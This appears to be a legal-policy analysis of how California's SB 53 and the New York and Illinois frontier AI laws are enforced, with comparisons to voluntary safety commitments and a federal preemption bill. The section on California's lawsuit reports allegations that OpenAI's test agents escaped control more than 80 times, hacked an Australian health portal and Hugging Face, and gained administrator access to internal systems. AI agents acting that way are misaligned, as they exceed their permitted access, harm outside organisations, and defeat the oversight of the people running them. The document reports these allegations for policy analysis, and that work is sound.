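The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, agrees. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a poor argument against the three frontier laws, which place their main duties on large developers, though it may hold for state AI laws in general. Latham & Watkins also expect developers who already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois duties, with the audit as the main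 addition.

State lawmakers have mostly opposed preemption. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers died after the White House objected. At the December debate, he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of issues such as children's safety and fraud. His position is therefore closer to that of H.R. 9925 than his criticism of the three-year freeze suggests. H.R. 9925 did not include that freeze, and its narrower preemption clause had no end date.

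The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Its director, Alan Butler, told the same audience that courts could resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law in the ordinary way. A federal floor would give EPIC much of what it asks for, but industry would not get most of the uniformity it hoped to gain from a federal law.

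The bill has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought that a combined AI package could reach the floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

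Even without preemption, a federal law could replace much of the Illinois regime, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires any such law to include independent audits. The FRONTIER Act includes an audit, but it covers only the protocol, and the agency would have to decide whether that is equivalent to the audit Illinois requires.

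## Enforcing the duties when a statement is false or a protocol is broken

An auditor or an employee can show a state that a company broke its protocol, but the company pays nothing until an attorney general sues and wins. No attorney general appears to have brought a claim under any of the three Acts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safety of its testing, but apparently under much older laws.

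### Four kinds of violation

The penalty clause in the New York State Legislature's text, which closely follows California's, lists four ways for a large frontier developer to earn a fine:

- failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document"
- breaking the ban on false or misleading statements
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own protocol.

The first item covers both missing and deficient documents. Proving that a transparency report is missing is easy, since anyone can check the company's website on the day of the release. Proving that one is deficient is harder, because a court has to decide how much detail a summary needs to count as one.

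One decision can lead to several violations. Suppose the example developer's testers stop on day nine of the required fourteen, and the company releases the model with a report claiming that it followed its protocol. The company has then broken the protocol and made a false statement. If the report omits the test result, it is arguably deficient as well.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois raise it to $3 million for each subsequent violation. Courts can set a lower fine depending on how severe the violation is, but New York's Act does not define severity or specify when a violation counts as "subsequent". If the attorney general proved three violations in a single lawsuit and the second and third counted as subsequent, the maximum would be $7 million. The company would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has ruled on the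 first, which would cap the total at $3 million.

### Who may sue

All three states leave these penalties to the attorney general. New York's Act expressly creates no private right of action, and California's lets only the attorney general sue for the penalty. A watchdog group, customer or competitor that finds a broken promise can therefore report it to the attorney general or the press, but can't sue the developer over it. The main exception is that an employee in California who suffers retaliation can bring their own case.

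A single enforcer makes some sense when the duties are this new and loosely worded, since private plaintiffs would probably argue for many different readings of "material". But an attorney general who is busy, or who doesn't want to antagonise a large local employer, can let a clear breach go unpunished.

Victims keep their existing rights. New York's Act does not limit remedies under existing law, so a firm whose servers an AI agent damaged could still sue for its losses and might offer the broken protocol as evidence of carelessness. In California, a person who lost money through an unlawful business practice can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and could argue that a breach of SB 53 is such a practice. It is unclear whether courts would accept this argument, because the legislature reserved civil penalties under SB 53 for the attorney general. If they did, the plaintiff could obtain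 an injunction or their money back, but not a civil penalty.

### What the state must prove

These are civil cases, so the attorney general normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The table shows the two most important kinds.

| | False statement | Broken protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Text | What the company stated, where and when | Which version of the protocol applied, and what the clause required |
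| Subject | Catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the protocol | Any commitment in the protocol |
| Failure | The statement was false or misleading in a way that matters | The company did not do what the clause required |
| State of mind | Nothing to prove, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Nothing to prove, and no such exemption |
| Harm | Not necessary | Not necessary |
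| Typical evidence | The statement, set against internal records | The protocol, set against test logs and the release date |

The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. Suppose a tester misreads the calendar and stops after 13 of the required 14 days. The company checks the log with ordinary care, misses the error and reports two full weeks of work. The exception should protect the report. The missing day still breaks the protocol, even though everyone acted honestly, but a court would presumably treat the breach as minor.

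The company would probably have to prove that the exemption applies, since courts usually put that burden on whoever relies on an exception. That would help the attorney general, because the company would have to produce the records its managers read before they made the statement.

A vague protocol helps the company in both cases, because it is hard to break and a later claim to have followed it is likely to be true. If a judge disagrees about what a word like "appropriate" means, the company can argue that its own reading was reasonable. But a company that reports 14 solved tasks when the model solved 24 has made a false statement, no matter how vague its protocol is.

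It is harder to predict how a court would read an ambiguous clause. When a contract has two plausible meanings, courts often choose the one that is worse for the party that drafted it, and the developer drafts its protocol alone. But courts also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly. An attorney general would rely on the first principle and the company on the second, and no court has yet decided which one applies to a safety protocol.

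New York's Act also lets a developer argue that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. This argument has limited use because none of the four violations requires harm, though it might reduce the fine.

### The ambiguous clause behind GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for every model with high cyber capability or, as OpenAI maintains, only for the more autonomous ones.

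An attorney general would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's protocol under SB 53 in February, because OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI denied this, it would be admitting that it had no protocol for almost five months, which is also a violation, unless it had published some other document as its protocol.

The court would then have to decide what the disputed clause meant, because OpenAI's honesty would not be a defence to the charge of breaking the protocol. If the attorney general instead alleged that OpenAI had falsely claimed to comply, the ambiguity would help the company much more, since a sincere and plausible reading of an unclear sentence is close to what the good-faith exception describes. The broken-protocol claim therefore looks stronger for the state, though it is far from certain to succeed.

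California does not seem to have taken any public action on the allegation. That is not a finding in OpenAI's favour, because an attorney general does not have to explain why he has not sued.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

The Midas Project's second allegation depends less on interpretation. Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the group alleges OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories of risk and assign it a tier in each, or at least in the three categories for which the framework defines tiers.

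OpenAI later released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, these models' system cards do not mention the tiers and have no section for any of the four categories.

OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" in its compliance and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra. This answer is fairly good for cyber offence, where OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating in its older framework. A court might accept that rating as the required assessment under a different name. The answer is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI could perhaps argue that other tests of how its models behave amount to such an assessment.

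The missing tiers suggest one of two violations, if the allegation is right and no other test will do:

| What happened inside OpenAI | Possible violation |
|---|---|
| Nobody assessed the models for loss of control under the framework | Failure to comply with the protocol |
| Staff assessed the models, but OpenAI did not publish a summary of the results | Deficient transparency report |

The attorney general could plead both of these without knowing in advance which was true, then use OpenAI's records to find out. He would not have to prove that any of the models was dangerous.

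Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", so developers only have to follow through. That makes this a good first case for the statute. The promise is specific, the deadline is the release date and most of the evidence is public. A fine for a missing tier could matter even if it looks petty, because developers have little reason to worry about vaguer promises if a state won't enforce one this easy to check. As with the February allegation, there has been no official finding and no known action under SB 53.

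### From investigation to lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by announcing a formal investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws.

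Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, he alleges that:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards deliberately left out or removed
- it told the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, which was misleading
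- it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped
- it "failed to comply with its own internal policies"
- it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing
- it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

These are allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be trivial, but others apparently were not. The state alleges that an agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

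Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, report that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also denied that the company had stonewalled, and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The objection to being singled out is more a complaint about fairness than a defence, since a court can hold one company liable even if its competitors did the same. Whether OpenAI stonewalled is a factual dispute that the court can resolve by looking at what the company handed over.

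The dispute also suggests that a subpoena may be a slow way for officials to see what a developer has redacted under SB 53. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI responded to his subpoena with more redacted documents. He can ask a judge to compel fuller answers, but that takes time.

No court had ruled on the state's claims by the time of the press reports in November.

### Why the complaint rests on older laws

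The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the case as an action to enforce California's consumer protection laws and abate a public nuisance.

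SB 53 could still play a part, because a claim about an "unlawful" practice depends on a violation of some other law, which could be SB 53. But none of the press accounts mentions such a claim, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the state's case as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. California is most likely testing its older laws against a frontier developer before it tests SB 53.

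The allegations fit SB 53 only in part, even if all of them are true.

| Allegation | Would it violate SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Misleading assurances about secure testing | Only if they concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the protocol, and were not honest and reasonable |
| Failure to follow internal policies | Yes, if the policies form part of the published protocol |
| Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Only if the protocol promised those safeguards |
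| More than 80 losses of control | Not in themselves, and most would probably not even be reportable, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
| Thin answers to subpoenas | No, this is a matter for other laws |

The claim in the second row would be the simplest to bring under SB 53, but it depends on which policies Bonta means. OpenAI's protocol covers internal use of its models only "in some cases", so a breach of some other internal rule on testing might not count as a violation. This is a practical drawback of letting a developer choose what goes into the binding document.

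The older laws also offer more remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it acquired through unfair competition, and give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief instead. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and New York's law provide only a fine, though New York's attorney general could perhaps obtain an injunction under a general state law against repeated fraud or illegality in business.

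The Unfair Competition Law also does not require catastrophic risk. To decide whether a statement is "fraudulent" under the law, California courts generally ask whether it was likely to deceive the public, so Bonta can challenge a claim about secure test environments without linking it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 may still be useful. Bonta may be waiting to use it until he has OpenAI's records, and nothing obvious would stop him from seeking to add a claim under it later. But if a state can bring the facts in this complaint to court without using the statute it passed for frontier AI, that statute has a narrower reach than its title suggests. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed.

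### Would a fine deter the example developer?

California's maximum fine for one violation equals 0.05% of the example developer's annual revenue, or about four and a half hours of revenue.

The more useful comparison is with what the company gains from the breach. Suppose that skipping a required test lets it release a model a month earlier, that the model adds $20 million a month in revenue, and that half of this is profit. The gain is then $10 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the test if

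G > p × n × F + C

where G is the gain, p is the chance that the state sues and wins, n is the number of violations the court counts, F is the fine for each, and C is the expected value of all other costs. With one violation, a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of losing in court, the expected fine is $200,000, or a fiftieth of the gain. Even if the company were certain to lose, the fine would take only a tenth of it. (The 20% is invented, and probably high, judging by how rarely the Securities and Exchange Commission has enforced officers' certifications.)

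The number of violations changes the result more than anything else in the formula. The table assumes that every fine is the maximum and that later violations in the same lawsuit count as "subsequent" in New York and Illinois.

| How the court counts | California | New York or Illinois | Expected fine at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation | $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million in each state |
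| Broken protocol and false statement | $2 million | $4 million | $0.4 million or $0.8 million |
| Both violations for each of three models | $6 million | $16 million | $1.2 million or $3.2 million |
| One violation per day for 30 days | $30 million | $88 million | $6 million or $17.6 million |

Counting violations per model does not help much, because releasing three models a month early also triples the gain to $30 million. Counting them per day is more effective. At a 20% chance of losing, the expected fine would exceed the $10 million gain after 18 days in New York and after more than 50 days in California.

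But daily counting is probably wrong in New York. The Act sets an explicit daily penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement but none for a broken protocol, so a court would likely infer that the legislature did not intend a daily penalty for broken protocols. The federal FRONTIER bill also states any daily penalties explicitly. Counting per model has a stronger basis, at least for transparency reports, because the company owes a new report with each new model.

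Under the older laws, the total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. Bonta asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted every misleading message that reached the public, the total could be much larger. In 2022, a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with about $302 million in penalties over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted a very large number of separate communications.

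If a legislature relied on fines alone to deter breaches, the fines would have to be large enough to make up for the breaches nobody discovers. If a company has a 20% chance of losing in court, the penalty has to be five times the gain, or $50 million for a gain of $10 million. Taking away the company's profit from the breach is a good start because the penalty grows with the gain, but the company would still keep the profit in four cases out of five. The EU ties its maximum fines to turnover, so they at least grow with the company.

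### Costs beyond the fine

Most of the deterrence has to come from C, the other costs. Suppose that losing in court would also cost the example developer:

- $5 million in legal fees and staff time
- $30 million in profit, because an injunction delays its next model by three months
- $20 million in profit from customers who leave.

At the same 20% chance, these costs have an expected value of $11 million, which is more than the $10 million gain. A rational company would therefore run the test, but almost entirely because of costs that SB 53's penalty clause does not mention, since the fine adds only $0.2 million. Without the injunction, the expected total falls to $5.2 million, and breaking the protocol would be profitable again.

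The loss of customers is the most speculative figure. Companies that sell to banks or hospitals have much to lose from a public finding that they lied about safety, but most chatbot users may never hear of a missing risk tier. Lansing compares OpenAI with Waymo, which pulled its driverless cars from highways across its markets in November after California's motor vehicle department ordered them off the state's freeways. The comparison is a little unfair to the attorney general, because the department could suspend Waymo's freeway access immediately, whereas no state agency can suspend a frontier model under SB 53, so Bonta has to persuade a judge first.

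Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, may matter more to the public than any payment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says California's lawsuit could lead to a court order for better monitoring and other safeguards, and to "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". If the records show that OpenAI also broke its published protocol, Bonta would have evidence for a claim under SB 53. The records could also help the fifteen other states that have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an industry-wide investigation.

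A company can avoid much of this exposure by settling early. Detrow and Myrow note that court cases can reveal what happens inside secretive technology companies if the parties don't settle before trial. The example developer might find it worthwhile to pay several times the maximum fine to keep its test logs out of a public courtroom. A state that wanted the information more than the money could require the developer to publish the logs, with dangerous details removed, as a condition of any settlement.

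## How the mandated duties differ from voluntary safety policies

An attorney general can sue over a broken safety promise only if a law gives it legal force. AI developers have made many such promises in documents that no legislature required: their own policies since 2023, the commitments they signed for the Seoul summit in 2024, and the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

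### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its promises were conditional. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and GovAI counted 12 companies with one by early 2026. Outsiders have no formal power over these policies. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

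The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to a common text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds.

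CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. That ranking is fair on enforcement, because the UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments without taking any power to enforce them. But the commitments' promise not to deploy is stricter than anything in the three state laws, none of which stops a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The White House accord is about oversight inside companies. Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have:

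- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which presumably means a company that breaks it will face criticism. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

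The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, though the White House has not announced any penalty for missing them.

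Outsiders can at least read the accord. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the federal government to examine frontier models before release, but the framework behind it was still confidential in September, so the public could not hold companies to its terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

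### Voluntary promises and legal duties compared

| | Company's own policy | Seoul commitments | White House accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Nobody; 20 companies signed | Nobody; six companies signed | Every developer above the thresholds |
| Who sets the standard | The company | The company, with input from governments "as appropriate" | The companies together | The company, on ten topics chosen by the legislature |
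| Freedom to withdraw | Complete | No penalty for leaving | No penalty for leaving | None while the developer is above the thresholds |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the company offers | Confidential details for governments "as appropriate" | An auditor the company hires | Incident reports and risk summaries for the state; in Illinois, an auditor from 2028 |
| Liability for falsehood | General law, and the state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
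| Speed of change | Days | Slow, since many companies would have to agree | Months so far | Years for the statute, days for a developer's protocol |

The laws differ from the voluntary arrangements most clearly on participation, withdrawal and liability. The example developer has not signed any voluntary commitments in Seoul or Washington, but the California and New York laws still apply to it. If it had signed the accord, it could leave next March with no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

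Mandated duties and voluntary policies differ much less in who sets the standard, because the state laws also let each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The argument that voluntary policies adapt faster therefore has limited force against these laws, because a developer can quickly rewrite its statutory protocol without waiting for a slow legislature.

Voluntary standards also carry a legal risk that statutory ones mostly avoid. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Competitors who agree to slow down may look like a cartel, but they have a much better defence if a statute requires them to do so.

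### False promises under older laws

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Federal law and most states' laws ban deceptive business practices. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has used the federal ban against companies that misled customers about privacy. The same reasoning applies to safety promises, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such a law.

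Consumer-protection law generally penalises a company for misleading people, not for openly dropping a commitment. Suppose the example developer signs the accord and tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, although it has hired nobody. A regulator could challenge that false statement about its current practice without any AI statute. If the company instead hires an auditor, ends the contract a year later and announces this openly, it has broken its word but has probably not deceived anyone.

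To count as a deceptive trade practice, a false statement usually also has to matter to customers. A bank may well choose a model because of claims about its security, but few buyers choose one because the developer has promised to stop training at a certain level of danger. A regulator would therefore find it harder to show that a lie about this promise was a deceptive trade practice. SB 53 removes this difficulty for frontier developers, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies whether or not the statement mattered to customers.

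### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was never fully binding. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible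 for that.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Protecting model weights from the most capable state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

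The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models. (For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.)

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
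2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

Anthropic and Karnofsky give several reasons for the change:

- **Competition.** If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on leading models.
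- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a pause on such evidence would mostly look like crying wolf.
- **Feasibility.** The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach the required security by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect.
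- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, and the federal government had done little.

In exchange, Anthropic offers more information. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers some models used only internally and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that reasoning depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also has a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

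### The critics' reply

In GovAI's analysis, the two writers began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one, but did not withdraw their criticisms. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm because it would have cost the company a great deal, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies the release will attract less attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The analysis suggests inexpensive commitments the company could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

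They also turn Anthropic's main argument against it, saying that if developers can't act safely alone, the company should push harder for regulation than it has. This seems right, and Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy states that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

The competition argument is plausible, but every developer can make it, and if each waits for the others, none pauses. The usual solution is a law that binds all of them. The three enacted state laws do not solve the problem because they bind each developer to its own protocol, so a careful company still has no assurance that its competitors have promised anything comparable.

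The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise, signed for the Seoul summit, not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Version 3.0 allows the company to proceed when risk across the industry is high, if it can show that its own contribution is small enough. Anthropic could answer that AGORA's text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, which it did, but nobody has the authority to decide whether that answer is good enough.

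### Did SB 53 apply to the change?

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the law apparently did not restrict the change, because the pledge was in the company's voluntary policy, not its statutory protocol. A footnote in the voluntary policy leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance frameworks, and Anthropic's summary of its Frontier Compliance Framework does not mention a pledge to pause.

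| Promise | Document | Can California enforce it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without adequate safeguards | Voluntary policy before February 2026 | No |
| Keep existing biological safeguards | Voluntary policy | Only if the compliance framework repeats it |
| Delay development when clearly in the lead | Voluntary policy | Same |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Voluntary policy | Same |
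| Reach the roadmap's goals | Roadmap | No |
| Follow the stated procedures for protecting weights and handling incidents | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Tell the truth about catastrophic risk | Any public statement | Yes, except for honest and reasonable mistakes |

The last row means that a Risk Report has some legal force even though Anthropic publishes it voluntarily. The company could stop publishing the reports without breaking SB 53, but the law prohibits it from making a materially false claim about catastrophic risk in one.

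An attorney general would have had a weak case for arguing that Anthropic's old pledge was itself a false statement in January 2026. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so it would be fair to question whether the company still meant what its policy promised. But Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise the policy, and a company can follow a policy in good faith while it drafts a replacement.

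The outcome would have been much the same if the voluntary policy had been the statutory protocol, because Anthropic published the new version and its reasons the day the change took effect, well within the statutory deadline.

Anthropic's voluntary rule on timing is stricter than the statutory one. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its safety policy by the date it takes effect, which would have prevented the example developer's 23-day dispute over which threshold applied. No state can fine Anthropic for breaking that rule unless the company's compliance framework also includes it.

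### How well companies have kept their word

The most direct study covers earlier promises that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric they wrote for the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

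A company that scores zero may still have kept its promise, because it can guard its weights well and publish nothing about it. But the zero does show how little outsiders can learn from a voluntary promise when nobody has to report on it. Under the state laws, publishing nothing about the security of its weights is itself a violation for a large frontier developer.

If GovAI's count of 12 companies with a safety framework is complete, at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had none about a year after the main deadline. The shortfall is less alarming because the signatories that met the deadline include the largest American developers, although their frameworks were often vague.

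Voluntary promises of access have a mixed record. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access has since improved, at least on paper. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

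### What voluntary policies achieved

Voluntary policies supplied much of the content of the state laws, the first of which came two years later. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, hoped that companies' practices would become a "floor" for regulation if there was enough political will, and thought they might otherwise be the best anyone could get. Legislators could require a safety protocol in 2025 partly because the largest developers had already shown they could write one.

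There is also some evidence that a voluntary policy can change what a company does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological weapons without its voluntary policy. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a written goal helped to settle disputes between them. He is not a neutral witness, but he also acknowledges drawbacks. The policy led the company to concentrate on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that this led it to neglect duller improvements. A statute that required particular measures could have the same effect on every developer at once, and would be harder to correct.

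### Does the legal minimum become the maximum?

Once a law defines what is enough, a company may see little reason to do more. Anthropic began work on its new policy well before Newsom signed SB 53, and none of its published reasons for the change depends on the law, so the fact that the change came soon after the law took effect is not clear support for this worry.

Some voluntary commitments, however, go further than the law. California requires only a confidential summary of risks from internal use, while Anthropic promises public reports with much more detail. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois will require any. If the Midas Project's allegation is right, OpenAI tested its recent releases under its older voluntary framework and neglected the risk tiers in the document it wrote for the law. The voluntary policy apparently still influenced its staff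 more than the legal one.

The law may have preserved coverage that a voluntary policy dropped. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and it removed references to cyber operations. The company's compliance framework covers all of these, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

But most of the recent promises came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and politicians had begun to demand action. Companies have a reason to exceed the legal minimum when they fear a stricter law, but they may not do so in calmer years.

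The most ambitious of these promises is to have embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a laboratory. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working alongside the testers could notice that a two-week test stopped on day nine, which an auditor arriving months later might miss. The evaluators' value will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on who can dismiss them. Either company could end the arrangement without breaking any of the three state laws, unless it had written the evaluators into its statutory protocol.

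## How the mandated duties differ from the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

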